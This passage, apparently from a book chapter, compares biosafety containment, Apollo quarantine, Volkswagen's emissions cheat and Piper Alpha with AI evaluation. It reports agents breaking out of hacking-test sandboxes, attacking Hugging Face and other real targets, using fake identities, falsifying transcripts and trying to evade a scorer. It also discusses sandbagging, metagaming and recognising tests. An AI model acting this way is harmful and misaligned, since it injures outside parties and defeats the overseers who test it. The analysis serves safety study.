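Containment let biologists do the kind of experiment they feared was dangerous. In a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH worked with polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can give them tumours. They put the virus's whole genome into weakened *E. coli*, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. If bacteria could pass on a working tumour virus, these mice should have become infected.

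The live bacteria infected none of them. Some preparations containing two copies of the viral genome end to end did cause infections, but far less efficiently than the virus itself. The researchers published these results in 1979. By then, specialists in infectious disease had met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the planned experiments could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. The strain was so adapted to the laboratory that it usually disappeared within days from volunteers who swallowed it.

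NIH relaxed its guidelines in January 1979 and several more times over the next few years, until most experiments needed little special containment. Tests of one virus in one bacterium could not rule out every danger, so NIH kept strict rules for dangerous pathogens and toxins. For other experiments, biologists had started with more protection than they turned out to need and reduced it as evidence came in. This worked partly because the hazard did not change, since K-12 was the same organism in 1979 as it had been at Asilomar.

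### Apollo 11's open hatch

NASA's quarantine of the Apollo 11 crew in July 1969 shows that containment can fail without harming anyone. In case the moon had microbes, the astronauts went from their capsule to a sealed trailer and then to a quarantine laboratory in Houston, where they stayed until 21 days after leaving the lunar surface.

Lunar material could have escaped quarantine when the capsule returned to Earth in the Pacific. The capsule released cabin air as it descended, and after splashdown a diver opened the hatch to hand the astronauts isolation suits. NASA could have lifted the sealed capsule onto the ship with the crew inside, but considered this too dangerous for them. In Houston, faulty equipment exposed some technicians to lunar material, and they had to join the quarantine. Officials were also prepared to break quarantine if an astronaut needed emergency treatment.

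Each of these decisions is easy to understand, since it put the astronauts ahead of microbes that probably didn't exist. But containment failed at exactly the points where people needed to get through the barrier. Earth was safe because the moon is lifeless, and NASA dropped the quarantine after Apollo 14.

### OpenAI's agents and the shared software store

AI evaluators contain an agent in a sandbox, a set of computers isolated from everything the agent should not touch. For hacking tests, they usually switch off the filters that would make a released model refuse, to find out the most the model can do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all found that agents in such tests had acted against real organisations.

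OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to turn known software flaws into working attacks. They had no direct internet connection, but they could install software from an internal store that many agents shared. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the store. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this around that time.

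On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised against stopping the test. A week later the agents' traffic made the store unavailable, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store with new protections by 6 July and resumed its hacking tests the next day. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

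METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the much larger episode that followed. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they entered its production systems and downloaded four private collections of source code.

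Hundreds of agents attacked a company while trying to pass the test. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these are probably impossible. According to OpenAI, these 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In METR's account, they had already found a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them as well, and they were looking for a way to evade that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built one.

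Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer asking whether its data was safe. It discovered its role in the attack only after a separate alarm on 19 July, when agents were breaking into OpenAI's systems. There they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

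### What OpenAI changed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the many signals OpenAI missed. The company accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. It has removed the shared store from this research environment, put risky agents in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls, and shut down the family of experimental models that did most of the damage.

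OpenAI has also expanded its automated monitoring of the reasoning that agents write down as they work. It expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is the right default, since on 27 June the staff had an alarm, found the cause and let the test continue. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the people who checked already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

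METR's investigation also has limits. Two of its employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what each agent wrote and did, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

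The two organisations also differ on whether agents tampered with the evidence. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both may be right if they are referring to different records. Recombinant DNA researchers did not have to check for this kind of tampering, because bacteria cannot alter laboratory records.

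### Anthropic's sealed tests with an open door

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

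These agents could reach the internet without breaking out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had left the test machines connected. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. Their task was to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of data. When they came across real systems, they mostly treated those systems as part of the exercise.

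The three models involved reacted differently to signs that this was wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on in all four of its runs. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It published the package, and fifteen real systems ran it. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though it had already broken in. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign about newer models, but rightly warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend.

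Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day the review began, and it has since promised continuous monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, which the first search missed and the company found in August while preparing transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. In October it gave six METR employees access to its systems similar to what its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

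### AISI's open connection

AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access because it wanted to know what a model could do with the resources of a human attacker, and because the agents needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

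In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. When the project's volunteer maintainer objected, the model used invented identities to pressure them, but the maintainer still refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it admits that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance and could easily have been worse.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). These rates are hard to compare directly because the runs affected one another: one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI also set up some runs wrongly, so that the task appeared to have no permitted solution. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

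The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides the source of traffic, and staff shut down every run within an hour. AISI had no monitor for the test itself. It is now adding one, along with tighter network controls and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Evaluators must also justify giving an agent internet access, which agents used to have by default.

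METR (2026) scanned its own evaluations too, and by the end of August had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### Replaying the attack

AISI and Anthropic published separate follow-up studies on 23 October. Anthropic restarted the worst run from a point just before the attack to see how often the attack would recur. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of replays and three other models attacked in 0% to 13%. Infobae reports in *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) that Mythos 5's attack rate fell to 13% when researchers edited its notes to warn that real people could be hurt.

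Warnings were much less effective once the attack was under way. The model stopped by itself in 2% of those replays, and in 5% when researchers showed it explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic says the model continued because its own progress notes led it to treat the plan as sound.

Researchers can return an agent to the moment before its mistake, change one sentence and run it again a hundred times, which no biosafety investigator could have done. This makes a single accident far more informative than it would be in most fields. The replays still don't settle why newer models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason. The improvement could come from better training or from a greater ability to recognise a test.

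In its own follow-up, AISI (2026) insists that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. AI control researchers likewise assume that a model may be hostile, and they test whether the safeguards around it would still prevent serious harm. Testers play the part of the hostile model, so the results are reliable only to the extent that the testers can match its abilities. In July, OpenAI's agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the store's developer knew about, which suggests that such testers will be hard to find.

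### A hazard that looks for exits

Bacteria escape containment by chance rather than by planning. When Curtiss's early strains found a way to survive, his group could remove the ability and measure the survival rate again, and NIH could then rely on that figure for years. An AI agent, by contrast, tries one route after another, learns from what it finds and may pass the discovery on.

OpenAI's July repair lasted less than two days partly for this reason. The experimental model had trained during the weeks when agents could reach the internet and leave one another messages through the store, and it had earned rewards in some training tasks for getting round the intended limits. Unlike bacteria in a leaking P3 laboratory, the agents that OpenAI tested against the repaired barrier had practised on the old one, so the first leak had made the hazard worse.

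The hacking tests also lacked much of the second barrier. NIH required weakened bacteria as well as physical containment for risky work, and Rowe and Martin used both even in a P4 laboratory. The nearest AI equivalents of a weakened strain are a model's safety training and the filters and instructions that surround it. Evaluators remove some of these to measure the model's full ability, so containment depends more on the sandbox just when the model is most dangerous.

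They could restore some of this protection with little effort. Neither Anthropic nor AISI had told its agents clearly which systems were off limits. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, running the same test with the instructions and software of its released products made models more than a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems. But nobody knows whether the reduction would be as large for the next model, and Mythos 5 shows that a warning may do little once a model has committed to a plan.

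Another difference, harder to engineer away, is that Rowe and Martin could seal bacteria and mice in the same laboratory and observe the whole process they feared, while an agent's danger lies in what it does with tools, information and access to other computers. If evaluators take these away, they may no longer measure the ability that worries them, and the agent is of little use. The barriers at Apollo and OpenAI both failed where engineers had to leave a way through. Apollo's engineers had to open the hatch because there were people inside, and OpenAI's had to provide a way to install software because the agents couldn't work without it.

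Evaluators can build a realistic imitation of the internet instead. But Mythos 5 mistook real computers for part of a simulation, an understandable mistake for a model that evaluators often test in realistic simulations. Better imitations could make this confusion more common. The tests at Fort Detrick didn't have this problem because the bacteria behaved the same way whether or not they were in a test.

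AI developers have also worked in the opposite order from the biologists, who started with strict rules and relaxed them. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models and concedes that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. A new model may be much more capable than the last, and developers have to choose the containment for a test before the results show how much the model needs. Following Asilomar's approach would mean assuming the worst about each new model and loosening its sandbox only as test results justify it. This would take developers time with every new model, whereas NIH needed to go through the process only once.

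### What the summer's failures taught

These incidents were ordinary failures, like the ones engineers learned from to make boilers and airliners safer. Outsiders suffered limited harm, investigators had detailed records, and the organisations changed their practices within weeks. Some of the lessons would have been hard to derive from theory. Before the summer, few people would have listed an unsolvable test question as a security risk. Impossible or apparently impossible tasks contributed to the incidents at both OpenAI and AISI, so checking that a test has a solution is now a containment measure.

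The lessons did not spread quickly. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but two days later AISI's agents began acting against outsiders, on an open connection with no dedicated monitor. Detection was also slow. AISI took three days to notice, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face breach to realise its agents were involved, and Anthropic did not notice its earliest incident for about seven months.

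Those delays were tolerable mainly because the agents were only trying to pass a test. Most of their activity stopped when their runs ended. They wrote their plans down openly, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automatic grader. The sandboxes had already failed, so an agent trying to stay free could have used the same nine days to copy itself elsewhere or cover its tracks.

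## Volkswagen's emissions software and AI models that recognise tests

The agents that escaped their tests in the summer of 2026 left records of what they did. A system that behaved well during every test and differently afterwards would leave testers far less evidence. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that worked this way in the United States for model years 2009 through 2015.

### How the cars detected a test

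Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to certify that the model meets emissions limits. The car is tested on a dynamometer, a machine that holds it still while its wheels turn, and has to follow a speed set for every second. The standard cycle lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 11.04 miles and averages 21.2 miles per hour. Regulators publish these details so that any laboratory can run the same test, but this means manufacturers also know which readings a car's computer will receive during it.

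*How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, analyses the engine-control software. The software detected tests using readings such as elapsed time and distance travelled. The test cycle sets the car's speed at every second, and therefore how far it has gone by then. A driver in real traffic will soon be ahead of or behind that distance. The software also read the position of the steering wheel, according to the University of Waterloo, and a car on a dynamometer doesn't need to be steered. If the readings didn't fit a test, the software disabled some of the emissions controls.

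Those controls removed nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of air pollutants, but were a burden in everyday driving. Some Volkswagens stored NOx in a trap that could fill up in as little as 30 seconds. To clear it, the engine had to burn a richer fuel mixture for several seconds, which wasted fuel and made more soot for a separate filter to catch. New York's attorney general alleged that the soot filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, although Volkswagen had to meet a standard of 120,000. Other Volkswagens treated the exhaust with urea, a fluid that owners had to refill. *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga* (Thiruvengadam, 2019) suggests that the company wanted to hide the refills, avoid warranty claims and keep the price below $35,000.

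### What the road tests found

Researchers had measured high NOx emissions from diesel cars on European roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to test the versions sold in America to show European lawmakers that diesels could be cleaner. It was not looking for cheating. It paid a team at West Virginia University, which included Thiruvengadam, about $69,000 to do the tests. In the spring of 2013 the team fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them on highways, in city traffic, and up and down the hills outside Los Angeles.

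ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports the results below. The legal limit was 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre, according to UBC Wiki's *VW NOx emissions WVU*. The last column is each car's road emissions divided by its laboratory emissions.

| Car | In the laboratory | On the road | Road emissions divided by laboratory emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit | 29 to 68 |
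| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km, under two fifths of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit | 13 to 54 |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, but about 10 times over it on hills | — |

The BMW drove the same kinds of route, so the routes alone could not explain the Volkswagens' results. But it also far exceeded the emissions limit on the hills, so high emissions on the road did not prove cheating. Thiruvengadam stresses that his team did not find a defeat device, the legal term for something that weakens a car's emissions controls in normal driving. He adds that data from three cars could not have identified one. California's regulator identified the device in its own long investigation.

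After the ICCT published the measurements, Volkswagen's head of environmental compliance in the United States wrote to a colleague, "It should first be decided whether we are honest." The company at first denied using a defeat device, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reports. According to an indictment described in The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Updated Emissions Cheat in 2014, Hid It From EPA and CARB* (2016), Volkswagen told customers that a software update was a repair, when it also made the software use the steering angle to detect tests more accurately. Volkswagen admitted the cheat in September 2015, more than two years after the road tests, and later agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and to obstructing justice by destroying documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

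### A cheat that nobody has to write

People built Volkswagen's cheat on purpose. According to a criminal complaint summarised by Automotive Fleet, Volkswagen's engineers realised they could not design an engine to meet the American limits, and instead began designing software to recognise the test. Contag and colleagues, however, found strong evidence that the supplier, Bosch, had created the code and that Volkswagen had enabled it. In either case somebody made a decision, so investigators could look for emails, documents and people willing to talk.

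An AI model could learn to game its tests without anybody intending it. Developers train models by rewarding high scores, and attending to how a task is scored can help a model earn them. Investigators would then find no line of code written to cheat and nobody who could confess to writing it. Regulators rely on heavy fines to discourage carmakers from cheating, but a fine would not deter a model.

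In one respect AI testers are better off. Volkswagen was hiding the cheat from the people who tested its cars, whereas an AI developer usually has good reason to want to know if its model is gaming a test, and has the model's weights and training records to search. (The developer also has a commercial interest in good test results, so this is not a complete comfort.)

Discussions of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested rather than used, often merge three claims: that a model can recognise a test when asked, that it does so unprompted, and that it behaves differently as a result. Volkswagen's software recognised tests unprompted and always changed the car's behaviour in response, but for AI models each claim needs its own evidence.

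### Recognising a test when asked

The broadest recent measurement is *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026), which gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered a few questions, such as whether the purpose of the conversation was to get something useful done or to measure performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

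They summarise the results with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a model gives three test transcripts scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real ones scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The test transcript scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

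The 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored higher than the company's older ones. These scores are well above chance but far from perfect. However, a scheming model could behave well whenever it was unsure and wait for a conversation that was almost certainly real. AUROC does not measure how often a model would find one.

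The measurements were also sensitive to the choice of models and questions. All six models in one comparison rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. A set of questions that worked well on one model could lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how well models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. They did not test whether the models answered honestly or were sandbagging, which here would mean deliberately underperforming to hide their ability to recognise tests.

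Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran similar tests in June on 37 smaller models whose weights are public. Twenty-four did better than guessing, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions improved recognition more than making it larger did.

Much of this recognition was shallow. The best AUROC fell to 0.622 on a set of prompts in which some real requests were laid out like benchmark questions and some test questions were written casually. Two models that had done fairly well dropped to about the level of guessing, because they had been calling anything in benchmark format a test. But shallow recognition was enough for Volkswagen's software, which could identify an official test with only a clock and a measure of distance because every official test followed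 the same published schedule.

### Noticing tests unprompted

Models sometimes say, without being asked, that they might be in a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues put four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, where the models had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and in 26.5% when it did not. The corresponding figures for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 were 17.1% and 12.7%. A model that mentions the possibility does not necessarily believe it, and the models often went on to treat the job as real.

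GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI could not see its reasoning. This seriously limits all such counts, because a low rate may mean that a model does not suspect a test, or only that it does not write the suspicion where evaluators can read it.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, traced where this kind of reasoning comes from. They borrow the word "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor its behaviour, even though nothing in the scenario brings this up.

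In one example, a version of OpenAI's model o3 had instructions not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, worked out that somebody could inspect its actions, and decided to obey. The model behaved correctly, but its reasoning gives no grounds to expect the same behaviour when it thinks nobody is looking.

The researchers examined o3 during training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which it wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability. The broader habit of metagaming increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in tests where reasoning stayed about the same length. This is the best evidence that attention to tests can arise from ordinary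 training, without anyone programming it.

Such reasoning was rare in real use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations inside OpenAI with Codex, the company's programming tool, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT conversations. None of the confirmed cases showed the model recognising that it was in real use.

### Behaving differently

Evidence that recognition changes behaviour is thinner, and some of it points in an unexpected direction.

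The clearest case of sandbagging in the metagaming study used a quiz. The model learned that a high score would have bad consequences for it, such as developers removing some of its abilities and not deploying it. o3 deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples late in capability training and in 10.8% in the released version, which also reasoned more often about grading and oversight. When the researchers reversed the incentive, so that a low score would block deployment, test-related reasoning no longer increased during training. The model did not have to detect the test, because it could read in the quiz that it was being evaluated. The result therefore shows only that a model may respond to a test's purpose.

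On detection, OpenAI cites earlier work in which o3's remarks that it seemed to be in an alignment test causally affected how often it misbehaved. But metagaming does not always improve behaviour. o3's metagaming increased during training, while its overall rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended about where it began. Sometimes the model recognised that it was in a test but guessed wrongly what the test rewarded.

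Nayan and colleagues changed only the framing of a harmful request. Across 35 models, average compliance was 18.0% with no framing, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If the models had been behaving well only for graders, compliance should have been higher with the claim that the situation was real than with the mention of a grader, but it was slightly lower.

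The same researchers then found the pattern in one model's internal signals that distinguished test prompts from real ones, and added it to those signals as the model ran, a technique called steering. Steering the model towards "test" made it comply with harmful requests more often, and steering it towards "real use" made it safer. The changes were about 7.5 percentage points. Steering with random patterns had no such effect.

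Volkswagen's software made cars pollute less when it detected a test. An AI model that recognises a test may instead behave worse, as Claude Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's hacking tests when it published a malicious package after concluding that it was in a simulation. A model may behave better because somebody is watching, or worse because it believes nobody real can get hurt. Testers therefore can't assume that a model will behave worse after release than it did in testing.

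None of these studies found a model that, like the Volkswagens, reliably passed its tests but misbehaved in ordinary use. AISI found no sabotage by the four models it tested, but it warns that its scenarios could have missed a model that sabotages research only when confident it won't be caught.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much evaluation awareness could cost. Suppose somebody wants to know whether a model is aligned or scheming, and the model passes a safety test. The rule for updating the odds is:

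odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (aligned model's chance of passing / scheming model's chance of passing)

If an aligned model passes a test 99% of the time and a scheming one passes 50% of the time, a pass is about twice as likely from the aligned model (0.99/0.50). A tester who started with a 10% probability of scheming, or odds of 9 to 1 for alignment, should move to about 18 to 1 after a pass, which is a 5.3% probability of scheming. If the scheming model recognises most tests and passes 98% of the time, the ratio is only about 1.01 (0.99/0.98). A pass then lowers the probability of scheming from 10% to 9.9%, so the test provides almost no evidence.

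Failures also become weaker evidence of scheming. In the first case, a scheming model is 50 times as likely to fail as an aligned one, so nobody should ignore a failure. In the second, it is only twice as likely to fail, so a developer could plausibly attribute a failure to bad luck.

Running more tests helps only if each one gives an independent chance of catching the scheming model. The table shows how ten passes in a row would change an initial 10% probability that the model is scheming, still assuming that an aligned model has a 99% chance of passing each test.

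| How a scheming model does on the ten tests | Effect on the odds of alignment | Remaining chance of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Passes each one 50% of the time, independently | Multiplied by about 930 | 0.01% |
| Has a 50% chance of recognising and passing all ten, and otherwise fails | Multiplied by 1.8 | 5.8% |
| Passes each one 98% of the time, independently | Multiplied by 1.1 | 9.1% |

The second row is probably the most realistic for a set of similar tests, because a model that recognises one of them, by its format for example, is likely to recognise the others. Technicians repeated the laboratory test on both Volkswagens, and each car's average emissions were below the limit, so the repeats revealed nothing more than a single run had.

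All these percentages are invented. To replace them, researchers would need to know how often a real scheming model passes, and so far they can only study model organisms that they have trained to behave like one.

### Damage to the other substitutes

Surrogate experiments become less reliable as newer models tend to recognise tests better. A safety method may work on a model too weak to recognise the test, but only appear to work on its successor because the successor recognises the test and behaves accordingly. Reactor engineers had to correct for the size of LOFT's core, but not for water that behaved differently when measured.

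Capability thresholds could give a model a reason to score badly, as the quiz did for o3. Fermi's neutron counts rose faster and faster as the pile approached criticality, but a sandbagging model's scores might level off just below the threshold, where developers most need to see them rise.

Sandbagging causes a related problem for safety margins. Testers can reduce random error by taking more measurements, which lowers the uncertainty *U* and lets them trust the margin more. But sandbagging shifts every result in the same direction, by as much as is needed to keep the model below the threshold, so repeating the test would only make testers more confident in a wrong result.

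In a containment trial, testers may have a model attack the safeguards meant to contain it. If the model holds back, weak safeguards pass the trial. Human attackers would not hold back, but they may be less capable than the model.

Outside review fails if the reviewers run the same kind of test as the developer. The Jetta and the Passat passed at the California regulator's certification laboratory. A team that was not looking for a cheat exposed them with a different kind of test.

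### Tests built from real use

The obvious remedy is to test models the way West Virginia University tested cars. After the scandal, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. A white paper on ICCT's *VW defeat devices* page gives a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in a car's software by testing the vehicle.

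AISI tried to make its simulated job resemble real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The researchers inspected the requests the tool sends, copied its functions and how it manages information, and compared the resulting transcripts with records of their own staff using it. On everyday tasks, even the best model picked out the test only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

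Models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios. Souly and colleagues separate two causes of suspicion, an unrealistic setting and an unusual task. Better engineering can fix the setting, but an opportunity to undermine safety research stands out even in a realistic one. They argue that a model given such work in real use would be just as suspicious, so the test would still represent its behaviour. This argument is reasonable for tasks that models already carry out, but it helps much less with the first critical try, because there would be no records of real use to copy.

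Another method starts from a real conversation, removes the last answer and has the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that even when they replaced the last nine messages, which model had written the original conversation still affected how much it looked like real use.

AI models may also refuse to help researchers. An AISI researcher asked Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.5, to help alter transcripts so that models under test would report being in real use. Sonnet 4.5 raised concerns about tricking models and refused until the researcher wrote a justification. A pre-release version of Opus 4.5 refused even with the justification.

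### Monitoring after release

Developers can also monitor how a model behaves in real use. If the model behaves well only in tests, any misbehaviour would occur there. Unlike a portable exhaust sensor, a monitor can automatically cover a large share of a model's use.

A model may take monitoring into account when choosing how to act. OpenAI gives the example of a model working where data retention is sensitive, which might conclude that nobody is likely to log its actions. It would then behave well only where it believed somebody was checking. Developers also turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests and improve the model's results on them, which may remove only the kinds of misbehaviour that monitors can detect and leave the rest in place.

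Monitoring can also detect a failure only after it has begun. The EPA says the Volkswagens emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx in normal driving, and Thiruvengadam's timeline includes an estimate by MIT researchers of at least 1,200 premature deaths in Europe. Regulators could still stop the sales and make the company buy cars back, but detecting a model's scheming after it has taken irreversible action would be too late.

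### Reading and altering internal signals

Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched 926 versions of the engine software and found a potential defeat device in 406. "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," said Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, in a statement from UC San Diego. The search was possible because the researchers knew the form of the cheat and had technical documents, found on websites for people who modify their cars, whereas no equivalent document explains what each of an AI model's weights is for.

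Researchers can still look for signs of recognition inside a model. Nayan and colleagues trained linear probes, the method that detected the sleeper agents' misbehaviour, to separate test prompts from real ones. They then reworded the prompts in ways that made some models much worse at identifying the tests when asked, but the probes still separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of at least 0.98. A model may therefore contain more information about whether a prompt is a test than its answers show.

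A developer could use this information by steering the model to suppress its signal for "test" during a safety test, then checking whether its behaviour gets worse. The aim is to lower a scheming model's chance of passing. If suppression lowered that chance from 98% to 80%, and an aligned model passed 99% of the time, then by Bayes' rule a pass would multiply the odds of alignment by 1.24 instead of 1.01, which is still weak evidence.

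The signal may not be the right one. In a small pilot on one model, the patterns the researchers found mostly reflected formatting. Steering at a single layer had little effect, and they had to alter three layers at once to get the results described above. Outside evaluators usually cannot try this on the most capable models, because companies keep the weights private.

The most tempting fix will be to penalise a model whenever a probe or its written reasoning shows that it suspects a test, but OpenAI warns that this may only teach the model to avoid detection. Adversarial training similarly taught some of the sleeper agents to recognise their triggers more precisely. In one OpenAI test, which pushed o3 to falsify safety records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of capabilities training and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. It is hard to tell whether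 the later training worked or the model had partly stopped writing such thoughts down. OpenAI is now using the reasoning that models still write down to check whether other detection methods work, which it can do only while that reasoning remains readable.

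## The offshore safety case after Piper Alpha

No single test can show that an oil platform is safe, so somebody has to judge whether all the evidence together is good enough. In several British industries, the company first makes that judgement in a document called a safety case, and a regulator then looks for faults in it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after a fire on Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people.

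### A pump with a missing valve

Piper Alpha had two pumps for condensate, a liquid that was mainly propane. On 6 July 1988 pump A was out of service for maintenance, and workers had removed its pressure safety valve. The fitter put off finishing the valve job until the next day, leaving the open pipe covered by a metal plate called a blind flange. About three and a half hours later pump B failed and would not restart.

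The operators needed a pump to keep production going. According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, the operators believed they only had to reconnect pump A's electricity to start it. The two maintenance jobs had separate permits, but staff had not cross-referenced the permits and had probably filed them in different places. Soon after pump A started, the flange leaked.

According to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, the public inquiry concluded that a leak of as little as 30 kilograms of condensate over thirty seconds probably caused the first explosion. Little physical evidence remained, and none of the platform's senior managers had survived. The inquiry could not conclusively rule out many of the other explanations. Unlike the Mars Observer investigators, however, it could question survivors.

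The explosion started an oil fire whose smoke covered the accommodation. After 20 minutes the fire burned through a riser, a pipe that carried gas between the platform and a pipeline on the seabed, and the gas became a huge jet of flame. Most of the people on board were trapped in the accommodation, and smoke cut them off from the lifeboats. About 62 men escaped, mainly by climbing down knotted ropes or jumping, according to GlobalSpec's *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*.

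Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, said he had "imagined it would be concerned with hardware" but soon found poor safety management throughout, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years*. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that the operator, Occidental Petroleum, concluded that its permit system worked because it had heard of no problems. Occidental also kept the diesel fire pumps on manual control during diving operations, despite a recommendation to change this, and the manual control hindered the water system during the fire.

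### From rules to arguments

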